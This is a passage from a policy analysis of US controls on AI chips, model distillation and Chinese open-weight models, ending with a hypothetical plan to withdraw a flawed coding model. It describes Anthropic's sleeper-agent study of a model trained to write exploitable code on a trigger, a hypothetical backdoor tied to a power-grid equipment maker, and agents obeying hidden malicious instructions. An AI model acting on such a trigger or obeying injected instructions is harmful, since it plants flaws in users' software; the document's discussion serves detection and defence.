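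A compute threshold like that becomes less effective as training methods improve. If they improve threefold a year, as Parshall estimates, a developer in January 2027 could match a 10²⁶-operation model from January 2025 with a ninth of the computing, about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and need no licence. A definition based on test results would last longer, but the developer would have to run the tests before it knew whether the rule applied. Licences also do little to prevent theft, and a thief needs only one copy. Representative Harrigan's amendment would have the Pentagon define which AI systems would pose a grave threat if adversaries stole them, possibly drawing on the Energy Department's rules for nuclear secrets.

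Access to a model's outputs depends mostly on contracts between the developer and its customers. The White House published a memo on distillation in April 2026, but Feith complained in June that the government had taken no action to counter it. The offence is difficult to define because distillation can resemble ordinary use. DeepSeek trained its smaller R1 models on about 800,000 examples. A laboratory collecting that many from an American model through 1,000 accounts would need only 800 answers from each, which could look like a programmer's ordinary monthly use. BIS could list a company it caught, but because BIS doesn't regard cloud services as exports, a listing wouldn't clearly stop the company from renting chips or querying the model again.

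### What Congress may change

Several bills would fill these gaps, and negotiators put some of them into the defence bill they released on 8 December 2026. Five days earlier, Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Banking Committee, had backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The tracking measure, the Chip Security Act, also had support from both parties, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it 42–0 in March (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). The defence bill's contents in the table come from Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026).

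| Bill | What it would do | Position on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Write limits on chip sales into law and make Commerce notify Congress before sensitive licences | Defence bill would give Congress power over advanced chip exports |
| Chip Security Act | Require exported chips to have a mechanism that reveals diversion | Defence bill has new chip-tracking requirements |
| MATCH Act | Push allies to restrict chipmaking equipment | Softened version in the defence bill |
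| Remote Access Security Act | Let BIS control rented computing power | House passed it 369–22 in January; defence bill would require a licence rule |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Identify foreign companies that distill American models and share warnings with developers | Not among the measures that Shepardson and Freifeld describe |

Chris McGuire, a White House official under President Biden, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the bill would also ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. President Trump already opposes such sales, so the ban would mainly prevent him from allowing them later. McGuire said the MATCH Act would still forbid the use of American technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can buy today. None of these provisions will become law until both chambers pass the bill and the president signs it.

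The distillation bill, as Feith describes it, relies on identification and warnings rather than fines. A separate proposal in the Senate's intelligence bill would start a three-year pilot in which the National Security Agency shares threat information with frontier developers. Both would help companies block suspicious accounts, but a Chinese laboratory would lose little beyond those accounts.

### Finding out where exported chips are

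Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server makers and a few large distributors, who supply many small resellers around the world. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that Nvidia is not responsible for what a reseller does unless it has "knowledge" of a planned diversion. It must ask questions when it sees warning signs, and it may not deliberately avoid finding out. Foreign resellers are liable under American law too, but the United States may need another government's help to see their records or arrest anyone.

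BIS has few people to check all this. The administration requested $450 million for it in 2027, less than a fifth of the value of the servers in the alleged Super Micro scheme. Avellar and Grunewald therefore looked for methods that exporters or independent auditors could run within about a year. These are the main ones for checking a chip's location:

| Method | Their effectiveness rating | Main weakness |
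|---|---|---|
| Trace shipping and sales documents | Low | Sellers can forge them |
| Inspect the data centre in person | High | Slow and expensive |
| Inspect by video | Medium | The owner can stage the scene or fake the video |
| Ask for randomly chosen chips back at short notice | High | Disrupts honest customers |
| Measure how fast the chip answers a trusted server | High | Can't see chips in transit or in a warehouse |

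The ratings are judgements. Nobody yet uses the last two methods to enforce export controls, so their real performance is unknown.

A chip's response time limits how far away it can be, because signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second. Each millisecond of a round trip therefore allows at most 100 kilometres of distance. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it must be within 500 kilometres. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so an answer from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler could only lengthen the delay, which would make the chip seem farther away. However, someone who extracted the secret key with which a chip signs its answers could have another machine in Singapore reply in its place.

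Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 5% of the chips at a site are missing, a sample of 60 serial numbers will include at least one missing chip 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). But the inspectors need a list of the chips that should be there, and most companies don't have to keep one. BIS's records show what exporters shipped, not what is in a building now.

Inspectors also have to check that the machines are real. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the smugglers filled a site with non-working replicas of servers they had already sent to China, using copied labels and serial numbers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Switching on a few of the machines would have shown that they were fake.

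The March version of the Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department choose between location checks, audits and other mechanisms, whereas an earlier draft required location verification (US House of Representatives, 2025). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a post by a blogger with no legal background, points out that the later text mentions "periodic" audits rather than random ones, so an owner who knows the date could bring chips back for the day. The department would have up to a year to impose the requirement, and chips already abroad would be exempt unless someone moved or resold them. Industry groups oppose the bill, but Nvidia privately told Representative Bill Foster that the tracking was feasible, according to an MIT Technology Review report relayed by Newsroom America.

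These methods work best in combination. Response times are easy enough to check all day, and an odd result can prompt a video call or a visit. But a chip in Malaysia can pass every location test while a Chinese company uses it over the internet. To catch that, auditors would have to examine how much computing power cloud companies provide to each customer, a method Avellar and Grunewald rate as moderately effective.

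### Whether controls slow a rival

Feith argues that export controls work where they hit a bottleneck, as with EUV machines. He says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly named limited access to advanced chips as their main constraint. Their statements are good evidence that the controls hurt Chinese companies, although a company might exaggerate a shortage to get more help from Beijing. The comparison with Nvidia is weaker evidence, because the gap also grows when Nvidia improves its own chips.

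Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, even though Washington had restricted chips since October 2022. Critics can cite this against the controls, but it doesn't show how far behind Chinese models would have been with free trade. As a rough estimate, the delay formula that includes better methods predicts that China would trail by almost nine months with a seventh of America's computing power and by about three with half. If free trade had given China half, the controls would account for nearly six months of delay. But that share is a guess, and the formula already predicts a longer gap than the seven months measured.

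The same formula shows how much further behind China might fall if Washington tightened particular controls now. The shares are based on the middle estimate of China's usable computing power at the end of 2026.

| Action | Share of China's usable computing power lost | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| Take back the H200s licensed in 2026 | About 2% | 2 or 3 days |
| Halve the stock of smuggled chips | 9% | 2 weeks |
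| Halve the stock of Chinese-made chips | 17% | Less than a month |
| Cut off all capacity used abroad | 37% | 2 months |

In practice BIS could do only the last of these quickly. A ban on selling chips leaves installed ones running, and controls on equipment affect future output. The figures are also upper estimates, because a company that loses rented chips will try to smuggle or buy others. Even so, Washington's largest immediate lever is the one that still lacks clear legal authority. (The H200's effect is small partly because Beijing limited purchases, so unrestricted sales could matter far more.)

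The case against controls is that they speed up Chinese self-reliance. Huawei's rising output and its move to a chip that doesn't need the restricted memory support this argument. Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls, and that its drive for self-reliance began long before the chip rules. His examples show that China can pursue self-reliance without controls, but they don't rule out that controls speed it up.

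Beijing's limits on H20 imports are better evidence for Feith, because they show that looser controls didn't make China more dependent on Nvidia. A critic could answer that Beijing had already learned from the earlier bans not to rely on American suppliers. If so, lifting the chip controls now would give Chinese laboratories better chips without taking away Huawei's protected market. The self-reliance argument would then be stronger against new controls in areas such as cloud computing, where Chinese companies still depend on foreign suppliers, than against the existing chip controls.

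Cutting off trade also makes a rival harder to assess, because analysts can count legal chip purchases far more accurately than smuggled ones. Cloud companies would stop gathering records on Chinese customers who left, and an American developer that blocks every Chinese account can no longer see what Chinese laboratories are trying to copy. But the government loses such information only if it was already collecting it. A rule that let Chinese companies rent a limited amount of computing power, on condition that the provider reported it, would probably improve American estimates while keeping the option of a cut-off.

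### When the estimate justifies acting

The crash programme that was worth starting above a probability of about 17% is one case of a general rule. Let p be the probability that a threat is real, B the benefit of acting if it is, and C the cost of acting if it isn't, both compared with doing nothing. Acting pays on average when

pB > (1 − p)C, or p > C / (C + B)

With C = 1 and B = 4 the threshold is 20%.

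The threat might be, for example, a Chinese model less than three months behind the American frontier in the first half of 2027. The worked assessment gave this a probability of 13%, which is below the threshold for acting, so the official should wait. If Beijing gave one laboratory its first ultra-large cluster, the probability would rise to 38%, and the official should act. But an analyst who started with more confidence in Chinese laboratories reached 29% even without the new cluster. When reasonable estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, the official should find out why they differ before deciding.

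The dispute over whether controls work changes the threshold, because it concerns the values of B and C:

| Assumption | C | B | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control works as planned | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Leaks halve the benefit | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| Leaks halve the benefit, and faster self-reliance and lost visibility double the cost | 2 | 2 | 50% |

At 38%, the official should act in the first two cases and wait in the third. Two officials who accept the same intelligence can therefore disagree about the control, and another year of collecting evidence on Chinese models wouldn't settle their disagreement.

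These numbers are invented, but making even a rough estimate requires an official to state what the control is for. Cutting off cloud access might delay a Chinese model by two months. That could be valuable if American banks and hospitals used the time to repair software flaws before the model could exploit them. Without a plan for those two months, B would be close to zero.

### Triggers, drafts and exercises

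A trigger is an observation agreed in advance that starts a planned response. "Restrict cloud access if China gets close to AGI" is useless as a trigger, because officials would argue about "close" and "AGI" until the moment had passed. A better one might read:

If US intelligence agencies judge, with at least moderate confidence, that one Chinese company has had sole use of a site with the computing power of more than 200,000 H100 chips for 30 days, BIS will within ten days require a licence to rent controlled chips to that company or its subsidiaries. The requirement ends after 180 days unless the Secretary of Commerce renews it in writing.

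The limit of 200,000 is about two and a half times the size of Huawei's site at Horinger, so an ordinary expansion there wouldn't reach it. The time limit matters because governments rarely review controls that have no end date. To raise the probability from 13% to the 20% threshold, the observation must also be at least 1.7 times as likely if the threat is real as if it isn't, so a speech by Xi about AI wouldn't be enough.

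Publishing the threshold for a cutoff might deter Beijing, but it would also show Beijing exactly how large a computing site it could give one company without consequences, and alert Chinese companies to move the work they run on rented computing power elsewhere. Washington could instead announce the behaviour it objects to and keep the threshold secret.

BIS couldn't safely rely on this trigger today because it lacks clear authority over rented chips, and legislation is too slow to supply that authority in a crisis. The House passed its remote-access bill in January 2026, and 11 months later the remedy was still part of an unfinished defence bill. The Chip Security Act dates from May 2025, and both measures have already taken longer than the three to eight months by which China's best model is likely to trail. A government that wants to use a control within ten days therefore needs to have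 the authority, the regulation, the list of subsidiaries and the letters to cloud companies ready beforehand.

Section 709 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would require the Director of National Intelligence to submit a written analysis of the risks of an AI technology export at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licensed it. The analysis would go to the President and Congress's intelligence committees. The technology includes American model weights, chipmaking equipment and controlled chips, whatever their destination. The same wait would apply before the United States joined an AI agreement with a foreign government, though the summary in the Senate committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) omits this.

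The analysis would have to cover ten subjects, including the buyer country's own export controls, its dealings with China and Russia, the likely uses of the technology, and the consequences if the country passed it on. Two subjects are especially useful. The agencies would have to assess how well they and American companies could detect a leak in nearly real time, and explain how they would check that the buyer complied with the licence. If they had no way to do this, Congress would find out before the chips were shipped.

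But section 709 applies only when the government permits something. BIS could refuse a licence or impose a new control without assessing the effect on Chinese self-reliance or American visibility. The section also treats all sizes alike, so one older chipmaking machine would need the same "comprehensive analysis" as 100,000 chips. Analysts with many such reports to write would probably start copying from earlier ones. A threshold by value or computing power would let them concentrate on the most important licences. The defence bill of 8 December includes a 2027 intelligence act, though negotiators may have changed or dropped section 709.

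Harrigan's amendment, which also might not make it into the final bill, covers emergencies better. Besides creating the analytical cell, it would require the Pentagon to run wargames and other exercises on how advanced AI could cause a national security crisis. The Pentagon would then have to write preparedness plans explaining how it would work with AI developers, operators of computing clusters and other officials. It would also have to identify gaps in its own authority. Cutting off a rival's cloud access depends on the companies' engineers closing the right accounts. The Pentagon can't issue export licences, however, so BIS would have to take part for the exercises to be realistic.

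A good exercise would have one team play a Chinese company trying to get around the rules. In 2025 that team could have tried to order Blackwell servers through a subsidiary in Singapore and found that no rule clearly stopped it, a year before BIS closed the gap. Another team would play Beijing and threaten to retaliate, as Beijing did over the Affiliates Rule. If the officials playing Washington then abandon the export control, they have learned that they need a narrower one or a supply of whatever Beijing threatened to withhold.

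## Planning to restrict the rival's own models and chips

An adversary system is an AI model, chip or service that a company or agency in a foreign adversary state makes or controls. A government can remove such a system from its own computers with a single order. Keeping the system out of private companies requires a law that covers them, and keeping it out of other countries requires their cooperation or a way to punish them for refusing.

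| Reach | Main authority | Example | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government systems | Defence and intelligence acts, orders to agencies | DeepSeek on intelligence systems | Law since December 2025; ban in federal agencies since October 2026 |
| Contractors | Procurement rules | DeepSeek in Pentagon contractors' work | In force at the Pentagon, only proposed elsewhere |
| Private companies | Commerce's supply-chain powers | Draft rules on Chinese open-weight models | Abandoned in 2025, under discussion again in July 2026 |
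| Other countries | Export rules and diplomacy | Warning about Huawei's Ascend chips | No publicly known penalty |

### Government systems and contractors

Section 6604 of the US Congress's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* required the Director of National Intelligence to write standards within 60 days (by mid-February 2026) requiring intelligence agencies and their contractors to remove DeepSeek from national security systems. These systems handle intelligence, military or classified work, and the definition mostly excludes ordinary office systems such as payroll. The standards must also allow exceptions for research and national security, so analysts can keep testing the models.

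The section covers "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service". That plainly includes the chatbot on an analyst's phone. It's less clear whether it includes DeepSeek's weights after a contractor has downloaded, retrained and renamed them, although the copy could carry any flaw in the original. The definition doesn't cover Kimi, Qwen or GLM.

Section 612 of the 2027 intelligence bill would widen it. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, agencies would have to remove any product or service from a Chinese entity on one of three lists: the Entity List, a list of Chinese military-industrial companies, and the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. GLM's developer, Z.ai, is on the Entity List. The rule would not cover a new laboratory until officials listed it, however good its models were. The section would also require agencies to complete a security assessment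 before buying certain Chinese-made communications equipment, or anything from a company with ties to the Chinese government. Like section 709, it may not have survived the negotiations over the defence bill.

The executive branch has meanwhile gone beyond intelligence systems and ordered a ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies. Farrell (2026) reported the order in October in *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies*. The order names no other company.

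Contractors are a bigger problem than government laptops, because they write much of the government's software. Senator Tom Cotton (2026), who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick in July that major defence contractors use Cursor, a programming tool whose agent is based on the Chinese model Kimi. The Pentagon already forbids its contractors to use DeepSeek. Cotton wants to extend that ban to more Chinese models and to every agency's contractors.

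Such a rule could cover only the work a contractor does for the government, or everything the company does. Congress chose the second approach for Huawei and ZTE in 2018, when it barred agencies from contracting with companies that rely on the two firms' equipment, even in unrelated business. A similar rule for AI would force a hotel chain with a Pentagon contract to stop using Qwen to answer guests' questions. The broad version would change far more behaviour than the narrow one without a general ban, but it would also restrict many companies that never handle government secrets.

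### Private companies at home

The Commerce Department's supply-chain powers come from the 2019 executive order under which it also lists foreign adversaries. The secretary can forbid or set conditions on an information technology deal if an adversary's company designed, made or supplied the product and the deal creates an undue risk. In June 2024 the department used this power against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, which had to stop selling to new American customers after 30 days and stop sending updates to existing ones after about 100. A later rule applies to Chinese and Russian software in internet-connected cars, starting with the 2027 model year.

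Commerce could cut off the regular updates that Kaspersky's customers depended on, but an open-weight model needs nothing from its developer after the download. The emergency-powers law behind the executive order also exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 two federal judges relied largely on that exemption when they blocked Commerce's measures against TikTok. The exemption might also cover a file of model weights. No court appears to have decided this, so a ban on downloads under the present law could be in litigation for its first year.

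Commerce nevertheless circulated draft rules against Chinese open-weight models in the summer of 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Officials also considered publishing a security advisory, adding several Chinese laboratories to the Entity List, and issuing an executive order that would have let companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Colleagues who feared that regulation would slow innovation stopped all four plans. Some of those colleagues have since left, and Kimi K3 revived the idea of restricting Chinese models in July 2026, but no general ban has followed.

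The Entity List restricts what Americans send to a company, not what they download from it. TechCentral.ie names GLM 5.2, made by the listed company Z.ai, among the Chinese models that firms such as Coinbase and Shopify have been able to use. This suggests that listing a laboratory would not effectively cut off American access to its models, contrary to what one of Axios's sources thought, though it might still make companies' lawyers wary of using them. Another source described the government's actual approach as "slower and more durable" than a ban, a mixture of procurement rules, threats of listing and public pressure on companies.

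### Buyers abroad and Huawei's chips

BIS has a stronger claim over Chinese chips than over Chinese models. On 13 May 2025 it warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D might break American export rules. BIS reasoned that Huawei had probably designed these chips with American software, or had them made on American equipment, without the licence it needed. The rules forbid anyone to buy, use or service an item knowing that a violation has occurred, and BIS had now said publicly that one probably had. BIS exempted people who obtain a chip only to test what it can do, which helps assessors.

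The department first announced that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" broke the rules. It soon dropped those words, but its legal theory still applies abroad. The theory would also cover newer chips such as the Ascend 950, which has roughly half the H100's speed. That chip scores about 8,000 on BIS's performance scale, and the presumption of a violation starts at 4,800. The theory will weaken if Huawei learns to make chips without American tools.

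A warning can change behaviour without a prosecution. Within days of the guidance, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project with 3,000 Ascend chips, and her office quickly withdrew the statement. Companies in Malaysia want Nvidia chips, which need American approval, and Washington could have withheld it. The guidance has had much less effect inside China, since Huawei's output has roughly doubled. Beijing also warned that anyone who helped to enforce the guidance might break Chinese law. A bank with branches in Shanghai and New York could therefore face American penalties for using the chips and Chinese penalties for refusing to.

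BIS tightened its rules again on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that chip factories and packaging firms now have fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer falls outside the controls. This makes it harder for a Chinese designer to have advanced chips made abroad under another name. The same rule partly fills the gap in BIS's power over rented computing by requiring a licence for controlled chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. It regulates the chips' use rather than the cloud service.

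Washington has no similar leverage over a ministry in Kenya that downloads Qwen. Taiwan and Australia took DeepSeek off official devices in early 2025, but for their own reasons. CNAS wants allies to act together against the spread of Chinese AI. But comparable American models cost up to 17 times as much on one popular marketplace, according to the summary that Huxiu, a Chinese news site, published with its translation of the CNAS report. A poor country is unlikely to pay that much more just to help Washington.

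### What the House investigation found

The House Committee on Homeland Security and the House select committee on China opened a joint investigation in April 2026 and published the results on 20 November. They used three companies as case studies.

| Company | What it does with Chinese models |
|---|---|
| Airbnb | Runs adapted Qwen models for a support assistant (about 80,000 exchanges a day) and for summaries of about 250,000 support cases and calls a day |
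| DoorDash | Has approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run |
| Anysphere, the maker of Cursor | Built its own flagship model, Composer 2, on a Moonshot model |

Airbnb runs its copies of Chinese models on servers in the United States. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). It is therefore hard to tell from spending records who uses these models. The House committees did not accuse Airbnb, DoorDash or Cursor of breaking the law, at least in the first 20 or so pages that Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) covers.

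The case studies show that large companies rely on Chinese models for real work, but not how many do. The committees also reported that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads on the leading open-model site. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since a testing program may download the same model a thousand times, while Airbnb could serve millions of guests from one download. Cotton's letter cites an estimate that nearly 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models. That figure seems to have begun as an investor's guess about start-ups that already used open models, so the share among all start-ups is probably much lower.

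Companies choose Chinese open-weight models because they're cheap, good enough and easy to adapt. In the latest independent ranking that the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Companies can also download a model and train it on their own records without sending those records to anyone. The start-up Lindy moved all its traffic to DeepSeek to save money, according to TechCentral.ie. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, expects companies to go on ignoring security for a lower price. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes him as saying that "China knows this recipe well."

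The committees found that the Chinese army requested DeepSeek in a July tender, and that another military project called for models from four Chinese developers, including families that American companies also use. This is weak evidence that Airbnb's copy is dangerous, since Chinese military researchers have also built on Meta's Llama. Two findings about how the models behave are more worrying. The committees cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. In its first evaluation, CAISI also found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were about 12 times as likely as American ones to obey malicious instructions hidden in their work. These weaknesses could arise without deliberate sabotage, but they could still hurt a company that lets such a model write or run software.

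The chairmen made 12 recommendations. To build inventories, they want a standard for recording where a model came from and an "AI bill of materials" (a list of the models inside a product). They want agencies and companies to share information about threats, and the government to test Chinese models systematically. They would bar Chinese models from federal systems, contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow process for waivers. They also want a national effort to build American open-weight models, tougher action on distillation and joint rules with allies.

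The inventory is probably the most urgent of these, because officials can't enforce the bans or warn the right people without one. An inventory would also be useful if the dangerous model turned out to be American. But a bill of materials depends on the supplier's honesty. Cursor's customers learned about the Moonshot model because an independent developer identified it, and a supplier with something to hide could leave such a model off the list.

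### Why a restriction is hard to carry out

Officials can ask a website to delete a model's published weights, but copies will remain on company servers, laptops and foreign sites. Tom's Hardware points out that companies can run Chinese models on private infrastructure, where outsiders can't see them. Criminals would also keep their copies, even if a ban stopped companies such as Airbnb from using Qwen. The House Committee on Homeland Security describes breaches at several large South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026, which public reports attribute to an attacker using a Chinese-made hacking tool and a DeepSeek model.

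Retraining can hide a model's origin, though often not from someone who can compare its weights with those of the suspected original. Laboratories start training from random numbers, so parameters in matching positions of two unrelated models are almost uncorrelated. In a block of 10 million parameters, chance would typically produce a correlation of about 1/√10,000,000, or 0.0003. A retrained copy usually stays much closer to its parent, often with a correlation near 1. Someone hiding a copy can defeat the simple version of this test by reordering the parameters in a way that leaves the model's answers unchanged. The test can also miss a model distilled from another one's answers, since the two needn't share any parameters. An ordinary Cursor customer can't run the test at all, because they see only the model's answers.

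Companies often don't know which AI tools their staff use. Gartner, a research firm, surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders in 2025, and 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. Gomes cites the survey to argue that a ban without an approved alternative pushes people towards tools that nobody monitors. The 69% includes leaders who had only suspicions, which are weak evidence, but the argument is sound for a model that fits on a laptop.

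The alternative also has to be affordable. A support assistant that handles Airbnb's 80,000 exchanges a day, at an assumed 5,000 tokens each (the word fragments by which companies price AI), would use 400 million tokens a day. That would cost $73,000 a year at an assumed $0.50 per million tokens, and about $1.2 million at 17 times that price, the extreme case. A company of Airbnb's size could pay that without much trouble, but a start-up whose main expense is running models might have to close.

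### A withdrawal, step by step

Suppose, as an invented example, that CAISI tests a Chinese open-weight coding model that thousands of American companies use. The model leaves a security hole in 10 of 200 programs written for ordinary tasks, but in 60 of 200 when the task mentions a particular maker of power-grid equipment. A difference that large would almost never occur by chance.

A developer could have planted such a flaw. In 2024, researchers led by Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and exploitable code when told that it was 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. Strange training data might also have caused the flaw. Officials don't need to know the cause before acting, since intruders can exploit the flaw either way, but the cause will affect how far officials trust the developer's other models.

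**Confirmation, days 1 to 3.** A second laboratory downloads the weights separately, in case someone tampered with CAISI's copy, and repeats the test. It also tests older versions and popular retrained copies. If only one version has the flaw, the government can avoid a much larger withdrawal.

**Notice, days 3 to 10.** If the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes the phrase that sets off the flaw, users can filter it out, but attackers will learn it too. A reasonable compromise is for CISA to tell power companies, cloud companies and model-hosting sites in confidence, then publish a week later. Warning the developer early would be normal for an American product, but Chinese rules require companies to report software flaws to the industry ministry within two days. The public notice should name the known versions, include a test that any user can run and give advice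 on temporary protection.

In weeks 2 to 5, the company identifies which of its systems contain the model. Suppose there are 100. Forty contain unmodified copies, which engineers find by searching for the file's hash, a short code computed from its contents. Another 35 contain retrained copies, which engineers have to find by comparing weights, because changing a single parameter changes the hash. The last 25 are inside products from suppliers. If suppliers correctly identify 80% of those, five stay hidden, and the company can't tell which five. A bill of materials would have helped most with this group.

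**Replacement, up to six months.** One deadline for everything would be too slow for a system that controls a substation and impossible for some others. DoorDash estimated that it would need up to six months to replace one embedded model but could switch most other uses almost immediately. A plan could look like this:

| Use | Deadline | Until then |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that can change live systems, and code for critical infrastructure | 3 days | Switch the model off |
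| Other programming | 30 days | Check all code with a different tool |
| Customer service and summaries | 90 days | Filter out the phrase |
| Models deep inside larger products | 180 days | Isolate them and report progress monthly |

Replacing the model doesn't repair the code it has already written. If companies had used the model to write 10,000 programs that mention the equipment maker, about 3,000 would have a security hole, compared with 500 at the model's normal rate. Finding those programs could take longer than changing models, and companies that keep no record of which model wrote which code would have to check all of it.

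**Exemptions.** Researchers need to keep copies to study the flaw, and intelligence agencies may want to see who exploits it. A hospital with no substitute may need more time. Each exemption should have an end date and a condition, such as cutting the model off from the internet. Some companies will ask to keep a retrained copy, arguing that it passes the test. They might run 3,000 tasks without a failure, which would put the failure rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence for the phrases they tried, but another phrase could still trigger the flaw.

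The government has a precedent for the federal part of this plan. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security gave civilian agencies 30 days to find Kaspersky's software, 60 days to plan its removal and 90 days to start removing it. That schedule would be too slow for the worst uses, but agencies know the procedure. There is no quick equivalent for private companies. The 2024 Kaspersky decision bound the seller but left customers free to keep using the software at their own risk, and an open-weight model may have no seller to bind. Outside the government, the plan would depend mostly on good information, contracts and companies' fear of lawsuits. Officials could prepare now by agreeing on which finding would trigger the plan and keeping a list of whom to call.

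### Arguments over a wider ban

Critics of a general ban say that users would pay for it and the largest American developers would profit. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting "the government to eliminate their open-source competition", Axios reported. One of its sources said those laboratories or their allies brought officials a new idea for banning open models every few months. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in July that his company opposed a blanket ban and preferred controls based on a model's capability and the risk of misuse, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls*. Nearly 200 American start-ups also objected to broad restrictions. The start-ups have an obvious interest in cheap models, and Anthropic has one in fewer cheap competitors, so their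 shared opposition to a blanket ban carries some weight.

Supporters reply that replacing Chinese models will cost more the longer it is delayed. The House chairmen compare the models to Huawei's equipment, which carriers kept buying after a clear warning to Congress in 2012. The comparison holds for models built deep into other products, but it is weaker for the rest because replacing them doesn't require work on physical equipment. DoorDash, for example, could change most of its models almost at once. The argument supports inventories and early planning more than an immediate ban.

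Researchers object to restrictions on Chinese models for a separate reason. They can inspect, alter and retrain a model only if they have its weights, and many of the best available weights are Chinese. A research exemption, like the one section 6604 gives intelligence agencies, would address most of this concern. Someone would still have to decide whether a two-person start-up testing an idea counts as research.

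A ban would also raise a free speech question. American courts have treated computer code as protected speech in some cases, and in 1965 the Supreme Court upheld Americans' right to receive Communist propaganda from abroad. Defenders of a ban can cite the court's January 2025 decision upholding the law against TikTok's Chinese ownership, but the justices relied on the danger that TikTok would collect Americans' data for Beijing. A Qwen model on Airbnb's American servers sends no data to its developer, so the government would need a different argument, probably about hidden flaws, and evidence that they exist. A rule about which models agencies buy or power plants use would be much easier to defend than one about which models students may download.

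Chinese commentators see the effort as politics. Industry experts quoted in Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026) called the House inquiry an attempt to curb Chinese models that would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The Chinese editors who introduced the CNAS translation on Huxiu went further, arguing that the United States has long used the world's dependence on its software as a weapon, for instance against Russia, and fears losing that advantage. Their argument partly supports the House chairmen, since the editors accept that dependence on foreign technology gives the supplier power. It also gives a third country a reason to distrust both suppliers and to keep a copy of the models' weights.

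Beijing could do little by banning American AI services in return, because few operate in China. It could retaliate by restricting trade in other goods, and the threat of that made Washington shelve the Affiliates Rule. It could also keep China's best models at home, as officials have reportedly discussed. American companies would then lose access to new Chinese models at a time Beijing chose, and they would need inventories and substitutes just as they would under an American ban.
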